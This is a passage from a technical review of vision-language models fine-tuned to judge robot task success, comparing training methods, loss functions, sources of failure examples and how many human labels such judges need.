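The three experiments showed that human labels in question-and-answer form can turn a model that scores at chance into a useful judge of familiar tasks. The experiments did little to test the harder kinds of novelty. Du and colleagues tested new tasks only in simulation, while every test on the real robot used the same arm, the same basket and the six tasks that the judge was trained on. They also didn't try a larger Flamingo, although they thought that one might generalise better.

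A follow-up, *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection* (Luo, 2024), applied the question-answering format to MiniGPT-4, an open-source model, using robot recordings from two Berkeley datasets. The tuned judge handled variations in language well but visual variations less well, and what it learned in one environment was hard to transfer to another. This doesn't directly contradict the gear results, because the base model, data and tests all differ. But Du and colleagues found stability with only one arm over one basket, and Luo's results are a good reason not to assume that it holds elsewhere.

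Luo also found that a handful of recordings from the test environment was enough to train an accurate detector there. *AutoEval* (2025), a system that evaluates robot policies with little human supervision, also relies on local tuning. It fine-tunes a vision-language model to answer whether a policy completed a given task, and starts from a pretrained model so that the classifier can tolerate small changes in the scene without many example images. Training a detector for one setting is a much more modest goal than building a judge that works on any task, and the evidence for it is better.

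The main complaint about SuccessVQA at the time was that it needed data from the target setting. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* cites it as a method that requires extensive fine-tuning, and proposes using CLIP without any. Du and colleagues acknowledged that a robust judge needs enough data from the target setting, and added that a large model takes a lot of compute to run while a robot is working.

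Newer judges have kept the basic format but dropped some of the steps around it. Chen's detector takes the instruction, 10 frames from the attempt and, where available, final frames from additional cameras. It gives one verdict on the whole attempt, so it doesn't need a rule for combining clips.

Du and colleagues had moderate success training some policies on gear demonstrations that their judge had passed. This only required the judge to sort existing recordings. They warned that using the judge as a reward would need more work on its accuracy and on the effects of its mistakes.

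## How is a vision-language model trained to give a verdict or a score?

Du and colleagues tuned Flamingo's vision layers and had it answer in words. Three more judges appeared in 2026. RoboReward, by Lee and colleagues, writes a progress score from 1 to 5. RoboJev, by Chen, returns the probability that an attempt succeeded. Robometer, by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, returns a progress value and a success probability for every frame, and can also pick the better of two videos. The designs differ in which weights the training changes, how a program reads the answer, and what goes into the *loss*, the number that training is meant to reduce.

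### Which weights change

RoboReward and Robometer both start from Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba. Like Flamingo, it has a vision encoder, a language model, and a small fusion module that passes visual information from the encoder to the language model.

Lee and colleagues freeze the vision encoder and train the fusion and language layers. Freezing preserves what the encoder learned from its pretraining images, which should help with unfamiliar rooms and robots, but it also preserves the encoder's weaknesses. If the encoder produces nearly the same vectors for a gear on its peg and a gear resting a millimetre too high, the language layers can't learn to distinguish them, however many labels are used. Training can also erase some of what the language layers had learned about words and objects, because the 45,072 scored episodes cover only a small part of it. Lee and colleagues make three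 passes over the data with low learning rates and keep the version with the lowest MAE on separate validation episodes.

Flamingo's tuning had the opposite risks. Its vision layers could become too specialised to the cameras and objects in the training videos, and its frozen language layers couldn't adapt to the way robot tasks are worded.

Chen trains far fewer weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

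$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, so training adjusts $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank $r$ of 32, that is about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Chen uses rank 32 with $\alpha = 64$, which doubles the correction. He applies the correction only to the language model and trains 233 million weights, under 1% of a model with about 27 billion. The run took about five and a half hours on seven H100 GPUs.

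A low-rank correction can't make every change that full training could. It can also weaken the model's existing abilities, because it affects answers on every input, including those unlike the training data. Engineers can adjust its strength after training by multiplying it by a scale from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the full correction). Chen tested several scales, requiring each to keep AUROC no more than 0.005 below the base model's on each of four validation sources. All the scales passed, and he released the full-strength version.

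That check is meant to catch gains on the training robot that come with losses elsewhere, as happened with an older RoboJev with about 4 billion weights. As the scale rose from 0.25 to 1, its AUROC rose from 0.950 to 0.978 on the SO-101, the low-cost arm in Chen's robot-specific training, but fell from 0.820 to 0.750 on unfamiliar laboratories and robots.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared LoRA with training all the weights. They fine-tuned both Qwen3-VL and the already trained Robometer on RoboFAC, a set of about 11,000 robot successes and failures. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well the judge ranked attempts at the same task. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores about 0.

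| Starting model | Further training | Ranking ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | LoRA | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-VL | all weights | 0.102 |
| Robometer | none | 0.436 |
| Robometer | LoRA | 0.786 |
| Robometer | all weights | 0.802 |

Training all the weights helped only slightly, much less than starting from a model that already judged robots. A laboratory with one GPU therefore probably loses little by using LoRA on an existing judge. It is harder to tell whether to freeze the vision layers or the language layers, because RoboReward, RoboJev and the judge from Du and colleagues also differ in their base models and data.

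### Reading the answer

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

RoboReward generates its answer as text, a digit from 1 to 5. This requires no new parts, and the model can use what it learned about digits and rating scales before fine-tuning. But cross-entropy, the usual loss for generated text, ignores the order of the scores because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct token. If the correct score is 5 and the model gives it a probability of 0.3, the loss is about 1.2 whether the other 0.7 went to 4 or to 1. Lee and colleagues choose the final version of the model by mean absolute error (MAE), which accounts for the distance between scores, but only after training.

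A single digit also doesn't show the model's uncertainty. If a model puts 51% probability on a 4 and 49% on a 5, its most likely output is a 4, the same as for a model that is certain of a 4.

RoboJev keeps this information. Chen's program gives the model the instruction and frames, then reads the logits for "true" and "false" at the point where the answer would begin. With $z_1$ as the logit for "true" and $z_0$ as the logit for "false", the success probability is

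$$p = \frac{e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}{e^{(z_0+b_0)/T}+e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}$$

The biases $b_0$ and $b_1$ can shift the answer toward one side, and the temperature $T$ controls how extreme the probabilities are. In the released model the biases are about 0.0001 in size, so they have practically no effect, and $T$ is 0.9. If the logits are 2.0 for "true" and 0.5 for "false", then with zero biases

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.0-0.5)/0.9}} \approx 0.84$$

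With a temperature of 1, the result would be 0.82. Temperatures below 1 move probabilities away from 0.5, and temperatures above 1 move them toward it. Chen tried values from 0.25 to 5.20 and chose the one that made the validation labels most probable. With the biases at zero, changing the temperature never changes which of two episodes scores higher or which side of 0.5 an episode falls on. AUROC and balanced accuracy at that cut-off therefore stay the same, and only calibration changes.

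The two-token method is quick because the model doesn't have to write anything. The median time was 0.26 seconds per attempt on one H100, excluding video loading and decoding. The probabilities of "true" and "false" always add up to 1, so the model can't give a separate answer for unclear videos. If the gripper hides the object in every frame, the model can at best return a score near 0.5, and a user can't tell whether the video didn't show the outcome or the outcome was borderline.

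### Adding tokens and prediction heads

Robometer adds new tokens to the input and attaches a small network, called a *head*, for each kind of prediction. During training its input consists of:

1. the instruction and a short prompt
2. eight frames from the first video, with a progress token after each
3. a token that separates the videos
4. eight frames from the second video
5. a preference token.

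The model computes an internal vector at each progress token. One head turns this vector into a progress value, and another turns it into a success probability. A third head uses the vector at the preference token to predict which video is better. The prompt still includes instructions to answer "A" or "B" and to give progress as a number, but the predictions come from the heads, and the model generates no text.

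Qwen3-VL's language model processes its input from left to right, and each position can use only what came before, so the order of the input matters. The progress token after the third frame can use only the instruction and the first three frames, so its prediction can't depend on how the attempt turns out. The preference token comes last, so it can use both videos. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues put no progress tokens in the second video because those tokens could also use the first. They take the same number of frames from each video so that the model can't use length to judge quality.

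New heads start untrained, so they need plenty of training data. But they can give eight progress predictions and eight success predictions in one pass, which would be clumsy to write out as text.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues came close to a fair comparison of Robometer's heads with RoboReward's digits by training a version of Robometer on RoboReward's data alone, with five progress levels. On RoboReward's own test, its MAE was 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the RoboReward model of the same size. This advantage can't be attributed to the heads alone, because the Robometer version also learned from comparisons and artificially reversed videos. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion weights, did better than both, at 0.67.

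### RoboJev's loss and its pull toward the base model

Training on robot labels can damage judgements that the base model already got right. Chen tries to limit this with a loss that has two parts. For a training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = w_i\,\mathrm{CE}(y_i, q_\theta(x_i)) + \lambda\,a(x_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_0(x_i)\,\|\,q_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here $q_\theta$ is the probabilities the tuned model gives to "true" and "false", and $q_0$ is the base model's probabilities for the same input. The first term is the weighted cross-entropy with the label. The weights range from 0.25 to 4 and are larger for outcomes that are rarer within a source, so a source with many successes and few failures doesn't mainly train the model to answer "true". Artificial failures get a fixed weight of 0.5 because some of their labels are wrong.

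The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. If $q_0$ and $q$ are the two models' success probabilities, it equals

$$q_0\ln\frac{q_0}{q}+(1-q_0)\ln\frac{1-q_0}{1-q}$$

It is zero when the models agree and grows as they diverge. Chen applies it to recordings from research datasets such as DROID by setting $a(x_i)$ to 1. He does not apply it to ArmnetBench or to recordings shared by the robotics community, so training on those uses only the labels. The strength $\lambda$ is 1.

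A small calculation shows how strong this pull is. For one anchored example taken by itself, the loss is smallest when the tuned model's success probability is

$$q^* = \frac{w y + \lambda q_0}{w+\lambda}$$

which is a weighted average of the label and the base model's answer. Suppose the attempt succeeded, so $y = 1$, and the base model gave it 0.6. With $w = 1$, the best answer is 0.8, halfway between the two. With $w = 4$ it is 0.92, and with $w = 0.25$ it is 0.68.

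The same average shows that anchoring can also preserve some of the base model's error. If the base model gives a successful attempt only 0.1, the best answer with $w = 1$ is 0.55, which is barely a yes. Real training doesn't reach these values exactly, because all the examples share the same model weights. Still, anchoring makes sense only on sources where the base model is usually right. Chen's one anchored run did better on unfamiliar robots than his one unanchored run, but a single run of each is weak evidence.

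### Robometer's three losses

Robometer's loss is a plain sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$$

The progress loss starts from the steadily rising target $t/T$. The head doesn't predict this number directly. It spreads probability over ten bins, whose centres Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, a guide to a robot-learning library that includes Robometer, describes as evenly spaced in the range from 0 to 1. A target $p_t$ between two neighbouring centres $z_i$ and $z_{i+1}$ becomes a pair of probabilities:

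$$\text{upper bin: } \frac{p_t-z_i}{z_{i+1}-z_i}\qquad \text{lower bin: } \frac{z_{i+1}-p_t}{z_{i+1}-z_i}$$

If the target progress value is a quarter of the way from one bin's centre to the next, the lower bin gets a target probability of 0.75 and the upper bin gets 0.25. The loss is the cross-entropy between these target probabilities and the head's predicted ones, averaged over the frames. To get a single progress value, the program multiplies each bin's centre by its predicted probability and adds the results.

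Bins let the head represent two different possibilities at once. If it is unclear whether the gripper is holding the mug or has just missed it, the head can put half the probability on low progress and half on high progress. The average is then in the middle, so a user who sees only the progress value can't tell that the prediction was split.

The success loss is computed on imbalanced labels, because most frames of a demonstration come before the task is done. If one frame in eight shows a finished task, a head that always predicts "unfinished" is right seven times out of eight. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues therefore reweight successes and failures in each training batch. With a 7-to-1 split, balanced weights make the one finished frame count as much as the seven unfinished frames combined.

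Some operators keep recording after they finish the task, so each data source gets a cutoff, such as 95% of the way through a DROID recording or 70% of the way through one from a New York University dataset. Every frame after the cutoff gets a progress target of 1 and a success label of yes. Frames just before it get no success label, since even a person might not be able to tell whether the task is finished. A single cutoff per source is crude, but setting one takes only about two minutes.

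For the preference loss, the head returns one number $s$, and the predicted probability that the first video is better is $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The loss is $-\ln\sigma(s)$ if the first video is better and $-\ln(1-\sigma(s))$ if the second is. For example, when $s$ is 1.2, the model predicts a 77% chance that the first video is better. The loss is then 0.26 if the first video is better and 1.46 if the second is.

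With a common alternative, the Bradley–Terry loss, the model scores each video separately and learns to score the better one higher. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tried it and got a ranking $\tau$ of 0.33 on new recordings, against 0.64 when the model processed both videos together. They think the joint input helps because the model can compare details of the two videos directly. When they gave either progress or preference twice the weight of the other, the model ranked simulated attempts slightly worse than it did with equal weights.

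The run took about two days on four H200 GPUs. It had 6,500 steps of 64 pairs each, or 416,000 pairs in total. Those pairs contain at most 832,000 different videos, so the run can't have included all of the roughly 1.06 million episodes in the training set.

### Why steady progress suits demonstrations only

The target $t/T$ measures only the fraction of time elapsed. It approximates progress tolerably well in a good demonstration, because a skilled operator keeps moving toward the goal, seldom undoes anything, and stops soon after finishing. The target for one frame may be off by a fair amount if the operator pauses, but across many demonstrations early frames show less progress than late ones.

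None of these assumptions hold for failed attempts, and making the time-based progress labels end at a lower value wouldn't fix this. A robot may reach the mug, knock it away and spend the rest of the recording pushing at empty space. Progress could have peaked at any point, and a person would have to find that point.

An experiment with three versions of Robometer shows that a model learns little from elapsed time alone. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested the versions on recordings from three universities, in scenes absent from the training data. They measured how well predicted progress correlated with time in successful videos, and used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well each version ranked attempts of different quality.

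| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress targets, no comparisons | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Comparisons added, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The correlation is high in every version, including the one that ranks attempts poorly. A judge can get a high correlation on successful videos just by raising its score as time passes, so the correlation is very little evidence that it can recognise a failure. Training on comparisons improved the ranking, and including real failures in those comparisons improved it further.

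Human progress scores could give failed attempts a target too. The Robometer paper is inconsistent about how it uses RoboArena's scores. One appendix says the human score is the progress target for the last frame. Another says the scores are used only to build comparisons between attempts, because a robot can undo progress before the recording ends. The second approach is safer, although comparisons based on maximum progress can still put two attempts in the wrong order.

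### A score for every frame or one at the end

RoboReward and RoboJev judge the attempt as a whole. People usually label attempts this way, so nobody has to decide how complete the task was at each moment. This makes reinforcement learning harder, because the robot gets a single number after dozens of movements and has to learn through repeated practice which of them raised or lowered it.

Robometer's scores can show that the robot was doing well until it dropped the object, and a program can stop the attempt as soon as the success probability is high enough. But most of the frame-by-frame training targets are based on elapsed time, so the extra detail partly reflects an assumption that progress follows time. Scoring a live attempt also takes more computation, because the program reruns the model as new frames arrive, each time on a sample of the video so far.

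People can use an end-of-episode judge to score individual frames, but the results need careful interpretation. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues ran RoboReward separately on each frame to compare it with Robometer. RoboReward had learned to score how an attempt ends, so a weak result on that test is little evidence of how well it performs its intended task. Chen provides a tool that runs RoboJev on longer and longer portions of a recording. The resulting curve shows how the success probability changes as the model receives more of the recording. It doesn't measure progress, because a robot halfway through a task should still get a low success probability.

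Both kinds of judge work from a few frames. If Robometer's eight frames are spread evenly over a one-minute attempt, they are more than eight seconds apart, and a spill that someone wipes up between two frames may not appear in any of them. Using only the last frame is worse. On unfamiliar laboratories and robots, RoboJev's AUROC was 0.890 with its usual ten frames and 0.776 with final frames alone.

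### Predicting change or remaining distance

Some models predict changes in progress instead of an absolute score. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues describe VLAC as taking two frames and predicting how much progress the robot made between them, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the task goes from 30% to 50% complete, the answer should be 0.2. If the robot then drops the object and returns to 30%, the answer should be −0.2. Robo-Dopamine also predicts changes, called "hops", and combines them into a running estimate of progress. Its full version uses several camera views and a picture of the goal as well as the instruction.

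Small errors can add up with this approach. If a model overestimates each of ten changes by 0.02, the total is too high by 0.2, even though each prediction was close. A picture of the goal may help to correct the drift, but somebody has to supply one for each task.

Another option is to predict how far the robot still has to go, as the value function of $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, does. For a demonstration of $T$ steps, the remaining distance at step $t$ is $T-t$, and dividing it by $T$ gives one minus Robometer's progress target. Without that division, the remaining distance also distinguishes slow attempts from fast ones. A robot halfway through a 20-step task has 10 steps left and one halfway through a 200-step task has 100, although both have a progress score of 0.5. This is useful for teaching a robot to work quickly, but a yes-or-no judge shouldn't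 fail a robot merely for being slow.

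## Where do failure examples come from when most robot recordings show success?

The large robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, so a judge trained only on them could get nearly every training example right by always predicting success. Developers therefore have to find failures elsewhere or create them from the successful recordings they have.

The source of the failure examples affects what the judge learns. If they all involve one robot, for example, the judge can learn to recognise that robot instead of failure. Every method in use for getting failure examples can leave a false cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but doesn't show whether the robot did the task.

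### Stopping a demonstration early

The early part of a successful demonstration shows an unfinished task, so it can serve as a failure example. In *Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy*, Yang, Mark and colleagues (2023) used this idea for RoboFuME, a system in which a WidowX arm practises a new task for a few hours with little supervision. They labelled the last three images of each demonstration "yes" and all earlier images "no", then fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 to judge from a single image whether, for example, the cabbage is in the sink. Early images seldom show a botched attempt, so they also recorded real failures, fewer than 20 per task.

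The judge learns from these labels how a scene looks before and after the task, but some of the labels are wrong. For example, if a cloth already covers the block six images before the recording ends, three images of the finished task are labeled "no". The arm's position could also be a misleading cue, because operators often move the arm away once they finish.

Yang and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts from the robot's practice against a hand-written rule for each task. The last column follows from the two error rates.

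| Task | Successes missed | Failures passed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a block with a cloth | 80.9% | 6.3% | 89.4% | 56.4% |
| Fold a cloth | 59.8% | 1.2% | 84.1% | 69.5% |
| Move a pot | 81.3% | 6.1% | 86.9% | 56.3% |

The accuracy looks good only because successes were rare. The reported rates imply that about 6% of the images in the covering task showed success, so a judge that labelled every image a failure would have been about 94% accurate. The mislabelled images may explain some of the missed successes, although the robot's practice also looked different from the demonstrations.

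Yang and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning, missing a success does less harm than passing a failure, because a policy can exploit a false yes. They take the low rate of passed failures as a sign that such exploitation was rare. But there were so many failures that even a low rate produced many false yes verdicts. In the covering task, only 15.3% of the judge's yes verdicts were correct.

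Lee and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole videos. They cut each successful demonstration at an early, a middle and a late point, keep the original instruction, and give each shortened video a score from 1 to 4. A video of a robot moving a mug might get a 2 if it is cut just after the grasp, and a higher score if it is cut when the mug is above the sink. This produces examples of partial progress for every room and robot in their demonstrations.

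However, a skilled operator was driving the arm until the cut, so the clip shows a competent attempt that stops halfway. It doesn't show a gripper closing beside the mug, or an arm that carries on after dropping it. The judge can also easily recognise a video that ends in mid-movement without looking at the objects. Chen shortens demonstrations too, and warns that some of his failure labels are wrong because the short version may already satisfy the instruction. For example, "Pick up the mug" is complete once the mug is in the air, even if the operator keeps recording.

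### Changing the instruction

A video of a mug going into a sink shows a failure if the instruction was to put the mug on the shelf. Lee and colleagues create failure examples by keeping the video and writing a new instruction that it doesn't satisfy, a four-step process they call counterfactual relabelling.

1. GPT-5 mini receives one image per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
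2. It plans four ways in which the video could fall short of a new instruction, one for each score from 1 to 4.
3. Qwen3, a smaller model that sees only text, writes one instruction for each score.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the results against the video and the scoring rubric, and an inconsistent set goes back for another attempt.

In one example, the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. An instruction to put the pepper on the shelf gets partial credit because the robot did move the pepper, while an instruction to clean the pot gets a 1. The new instructions can mention only visible objects and can't ask for something that was already true at the start. The judge therefore has to compare the instruction with what the robot did, rather than just check whether the named objects are present.

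The same video appears with several different scores, so a judge can't predict the score from the arm's movement alone. But the original instruction for a full-length demonstration always has a score of 5, and a language model wrote all the lower-scoring instructions for the same video. If the two kinds of instruction differ in style, a judge could tell them apart without watching the video. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by correcting the originals' spelling and grammar and by asking the language model to match their style. Training a judge on the text alone would show whether any difference remains, but their ablations don't include this test.

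Relabelling also can't produce examples of a robot losing its grip, because the operator in each video did what they meant to do. The failures it produces show a robot competently doing a task other than the one in the label.

For Robometer, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues use a version that needs no language model. They take two recordings with different instructions, assign one of the instructions to both, and set the mismatched recording's progress to zero throughout. Many of the mismatches are probably easy to spot. If the instruction is "lift the mug" and the mismatched recording shows no mug, the judge only has to detect that the mug is missing. The zero can also be wrong, since a robot that puts a mug in the sink has made progress on "lift the mug".

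It is unclear how well relabelling teaches a judge to follow instructions in unfamiliar scenes. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used the smaller RoboReward model to train a robot, the model often gave top scores to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object. Relabelling should have prevented this mistake. The researchers were testing a competitor to their own model, but the result is still a reason for caution.

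### Playing a demonstration backwards

Shortened demonstrations never show a robot undoing its work. Robometer creates such examples by playing part of a demonstration in reverse. ReWiND, an earlier reward model, used the same technique to imitate failed policy rollouts.

One way to get failure examples is to make a better and a worse clip from the same successful recording, using three points in it, $t_1 < t_2 < t_3$. The better clip runs forward from $t_1$ to $t_3$. The worse clip either runs forward from $t_1$ to $t_3$ and then back to $t_2$, or plays the whole segment in reverse. With points at frames 1, 3 and 6 of a 10-frame demonstration, the first kind of worse clip shows frames 1 to 6 and then frames 5, 4 and 3. If progress is the frame number divided by 10, the targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.3.

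For the mug task, this can look like a robot carrying the mug towards the sink and then back to the counter. The result is training data for the judge with falling progress scores that nobody had to annotate.

Other failures look unrealistic when made by reversing a successful recording. A mug that the operator released in the sink appears to jump back into the gripper, whereas a mug that slips during a real attempt falls. The judge could learn to recognise impossible movement instead of lost progress. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues show one recording in which Robometer's progress score drops sharply when a robot drops a marker. This is encouraging, but it is a single chosen example, and Robometer had also trained on real failures.

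### Staging failures

Developers can also make failures deliberately. In some of the recordings that Navasardyan and colleagues collected, including those from RoboFAC, a person controlled the arm and made mistakes on purpose. In another dataset, REFLECT, the arm followed a script that set the outcome in advance.

Other developers start with a success and alter it. Navasardyan and colleagues say that AHA, a model that detects and explains failures, uses perturbed demonstrations. Guardian's developers built another failure detector and edited successful BridgeData V2 recordings so that the arm acts on the wrong object or leaves the right one in the wrong place. Chen describes ViFailback as a dataset of failure recordings that its developers gathered to diagnose and correct errors.

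Developers can stage failures to cover errors that would otherwise be rare. Because they know what went wrong, they can also use the recordings to train a model to name the error or suggest a correction. But people who stage a failure may choose an obvious one. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that ordinary failures are often less obvious, such as when a peg stops just short of its hole or a gripper looks closed but never touches the part. An edited trajectory may also contain an unnatural movement that the judge can learn to spot.

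An experiment by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues suggests that generated failures can help a lot in simulation. They trained one version of their model on 1,709 successful simulated demonstrations and another on the same demonstrations plus 1,929 generated failures, then tested both on simulated tasks absent from training. Adding the failures raised the ranking $\tau$ from 0.74 to 0.92, a gain of 0.18, compared with 0.10 in their real-robot experiment. The larger gain may mean that simulated failures resemble each other more than real ones do, although the two experiments also differ in their data and starting scores.

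### Recording failures that happen on their own

Robots running an imperfect policy produce plenty of failures without anyone having to stage them. The human-scored rollouts in RoboArena and ArmnetBench include slips, near misses and attempts in which the robot barely moves, so they resemble what a judge will have to score in practice.

Failure examples can contain false cues. If one policy moves jerkily and usually fails, jerky movement predicts failure. If robots nearly always fail at a certain task, the instruction alone predicts failure. A judge that relies on either cue will do well on average but may reject the rare success of a weak policy. In reinforcement learning those successes matter most, because the policy learns from them what to do more often.

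The larger limitation is the narrow range of robots. All of RoboArena's rollouts come from the DROID setup, and ArmnetBench uses a few low-cost arms. Running a policy on every kind of robot and having someone score each attempt would cost far more than relabelling existing demonstrations.

### Using verdicts from other AI models

Chen avoids some of this work by having other AI models label natural attempts. The robotics community had shared thousands of recordings through LeRobot, many without a usable outcome label. He gave four images from each episode to two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and kept the episode only if both estimated the probability of success at 0.9 or above, or both estimated it at 0.1 or below. He also discarded any episode that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had labelled with a different outcome.

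The training label is the average of the models' probabilities, so an episode might have a label of 0.96 instead of a plain yes. Chen then removed the episodes needed for validation, those from robots reserved for testing, and those from the 106 people whose recordings appear in his human-labelled test. This left 10,216 episodes for training, about a fifth of the total.

These episodes come from many homes and laboratories, and nobody staged their failures. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may make the same mistakes. On 135 community videos with clear human labels, Astra and Sol each got about 7.4% wrong. Both would be wrong on about 0.5% of videos if their errors were independent, but on about 7.4% if they erred on the same videos. Requiring high confidence should lower the error rate in either case, but it can't remove mistakes that all the models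 make confidently.

The models also received the same four images, so they would all miss anything that happened between images. Chen acknowledges that his filter may not remove such shared errors, and his tuned judge can learn them as if they were correct.

The filter also changes the mix of examples. Models tend to be unsure or disagree about borderline attempts, so the remaining episodes are probably easier to judge than average. A judge trained on them gets few examples of borderline outcomes, such as a mug balanced on the rim of a sink.

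### What happens without the synthetic failures

Lee and colleagues tested two of these methods by retraining the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward on parts of its data. The table gives MAE on the 1-to-5 scale, and the first row shows the base model before any tuning.

| Training data | Overall MAE | MAE on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
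| The same, plus relabelled instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus shortened videos (full data) | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Tuning without synthetic failures made the model much worse overall, probably because of the yes-saying problem. Nearly every source except RoboArena contributed only examples with a score of 5, so the model could learn to give high scores to anything that didn't look like RoboArena.

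On RoboArena, the synthetic failures made almost no difference. The three tuned versions are within 0.016 of one another, and all do better than the base model. When the training data already includes human-scored failures from a platform, relabelled and shortened demonstrations from other robots seem to add almost nothing on that platform.

Lee and colleagues conclude that natural failures from a single platform are not enough to train a judge that has to work broadly. That may be true, but their experiment doesn't test it in isolation. The version with an MAE of 1.450 was trained on both RoboArena and thousands of demonstrations that all had the top score. Those demonstrations may have caused the high error, and a version trained on RoboArena alone would show whether they did.

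The overall score also needs care because it weights 23 data sources equally, and 22 of them come from Open X-Embodiment demonstrations. The low-scoring examples in those 22 come from the same relabelling and shortening methods as the training data. RoboArena, the remaining source, supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 test episodes but only one twenty-third of the overall score. The improvement from 1.450 to 0.845 is therefore almost entirely an improvement at judging failures made with those methods. The experiment doesn't test natural failures on any robot outside the DROID setup.

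### Does the judge learn how the failures were made?

Navasardyan and colleagues object that the label of any constructed failure follows from the construction procedure, so if the procedure leaves a visible trace, a model can score well by recognising the trace. On RoboReward's demonstration data, a model might get many of the labels right by giving a 5 if the instruction looks original and the video looks complete, and a lower score otherwise.

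Lee and colleagues addressed this in three ways. They used GPT-5 mini to filter the generated examples strictly, included RoboArena's natural failures in the training data, and had a person check every label in the test set. The filtering and the label checks help make the labels correct, but they don't stop generated examples from being recognisable. A shortened video can be correctly scored 2 and still be recognisable as generated because it stops in mid-movement.

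The second answer is better. RoboArena's failures have human-written instructions and full-length videos, so the simple rule doesn't work on them and the model has to find another way to score them. It could still use the rule on other robots, because it has seen no natural failures from them.

Using GPT-5 mini to filter the examples may also have biased the benchmark in that model's favour. Its overall MAE is 0.691, better than the 0.811 of the larger GPT-5. But GPT-5 mini also beats GPT-5 on RoboArena, where people gave the original scores, so it may just be better at this task.

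The version of RoboReward trained without shortened videos provides some evidence for the objection. Its training data included relabelled demonstrations and natural failures, yet its overall error was slightly higher than the base model's. If those examples had taught it to recognise unfinished tasks in general, it should have judged shortened videos more accurately. Lee and colleagues take the result to show that shortened videos cover additional kinds of failure. But the model may instead have learned a separate cue for each source of failure examples, and the scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

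*FailBench* includes both natural and constructed failures, which allows a rough comparison. The 13 detectors average about 60% balanced accuracy on its eight sources of natural failures and about 65% on four sources with staged or synthetic ones. Constructed failures therefore seem slightly easier to detect, but the sources also differ in tasks, robots and cameras, and four sources is a small sample. The gap is much larger for Guardian, which scored 85% on the edited BridgeData recordings from its developers but only 50% to 57% on natural failures from five real-robot sources that other teams recorded. Some of that gap may come from unfamiliar robots and tasks rather than the editing.

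## How much human labelling is needed?

A laboratory may need only a few dozen labelled recordings to judge one robot doing one task in one place. Published experiments don't show how many human labels a judge for many robots needs, because developers get most of the labels for such judges without asking a person about each attempt.

### One robot and a few tasks

Du and colleagues studied how far they could cut the number of labels for their gear-handling robot. They retrained the tuned Flamingo and the single-task ResNet classifiers on 100 to 200 episodes per task instead of tens of thousands, then tested them on the same large set as before. The table shows balanced accuracy after training on the smaller sets, with the change from full training in brackets.

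| Task | ResNet classifier | Tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Insert small gear | 68.7% (−29.2) | 77.6% (−18.3) |
| Insert medium gear | 70.2% (−28.3) | 85.3% (−9.1) |
| Insert large gear | 89.7% (−9.4) | 93.2% (−1.8) |
| Remove small gear | 86.7% (−10.6) | 70.5% (−11.6) |
| Remove medium gear | 95.3% (−3.4) | 86.7% (+3.3) |
| Remove large gear | 95.7% (−2.7) | 87.1% (0.0) |

Flamingo lost less accuracy on five of the six tasks, so its pretraining may have made up for some of the missing labels. But the ResNet classifiers remained more accurate on all three removal tasks, and average accuracy over the six tasks was nearly the same, at 84% for the classifiers and 83% for Flamingo.

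Part of any drop in accuracy may occur because the model has no longer memorised as many test episodes, since the test set contains the episodes used in full training. Even so, Flamingo's accuracy on removing the medium and large gears barely changed when it was trained on about a hundredth of the data. One possible reason is that the small dataset had a similar number of episodes for each task, while the full dataset had five times as many insertions as removals. This balance can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on removing the small gear fell by nearly 12 points.

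The six tasks need roughly 600 to 1,200 labelled episodes in total, at 100 to 200 per task, or fewer if one recording can be used for several tasks. One person could label that many in a few days.

### Five recordings

Luo used much less data, fine-tuning MiniGPT-4 separately on 5, 10 and 25 recordings and testing it on 100 new images. A UR5 industrial arm at a single tabletop had to sweep a green cloth to the left side of the table in one task and put a blue cup into a brown one in the other.

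| Recordings | Cloth: balanced accuracy | Cloth: successes missed | Cloth: failures passed | Cups: balanced accuracy | Cups: successes missed | Cups: failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 73% | 30% | 56% | 16% | 71% |
| 5 | 92% | 14% | 2% | 94% | 9% | 2% |
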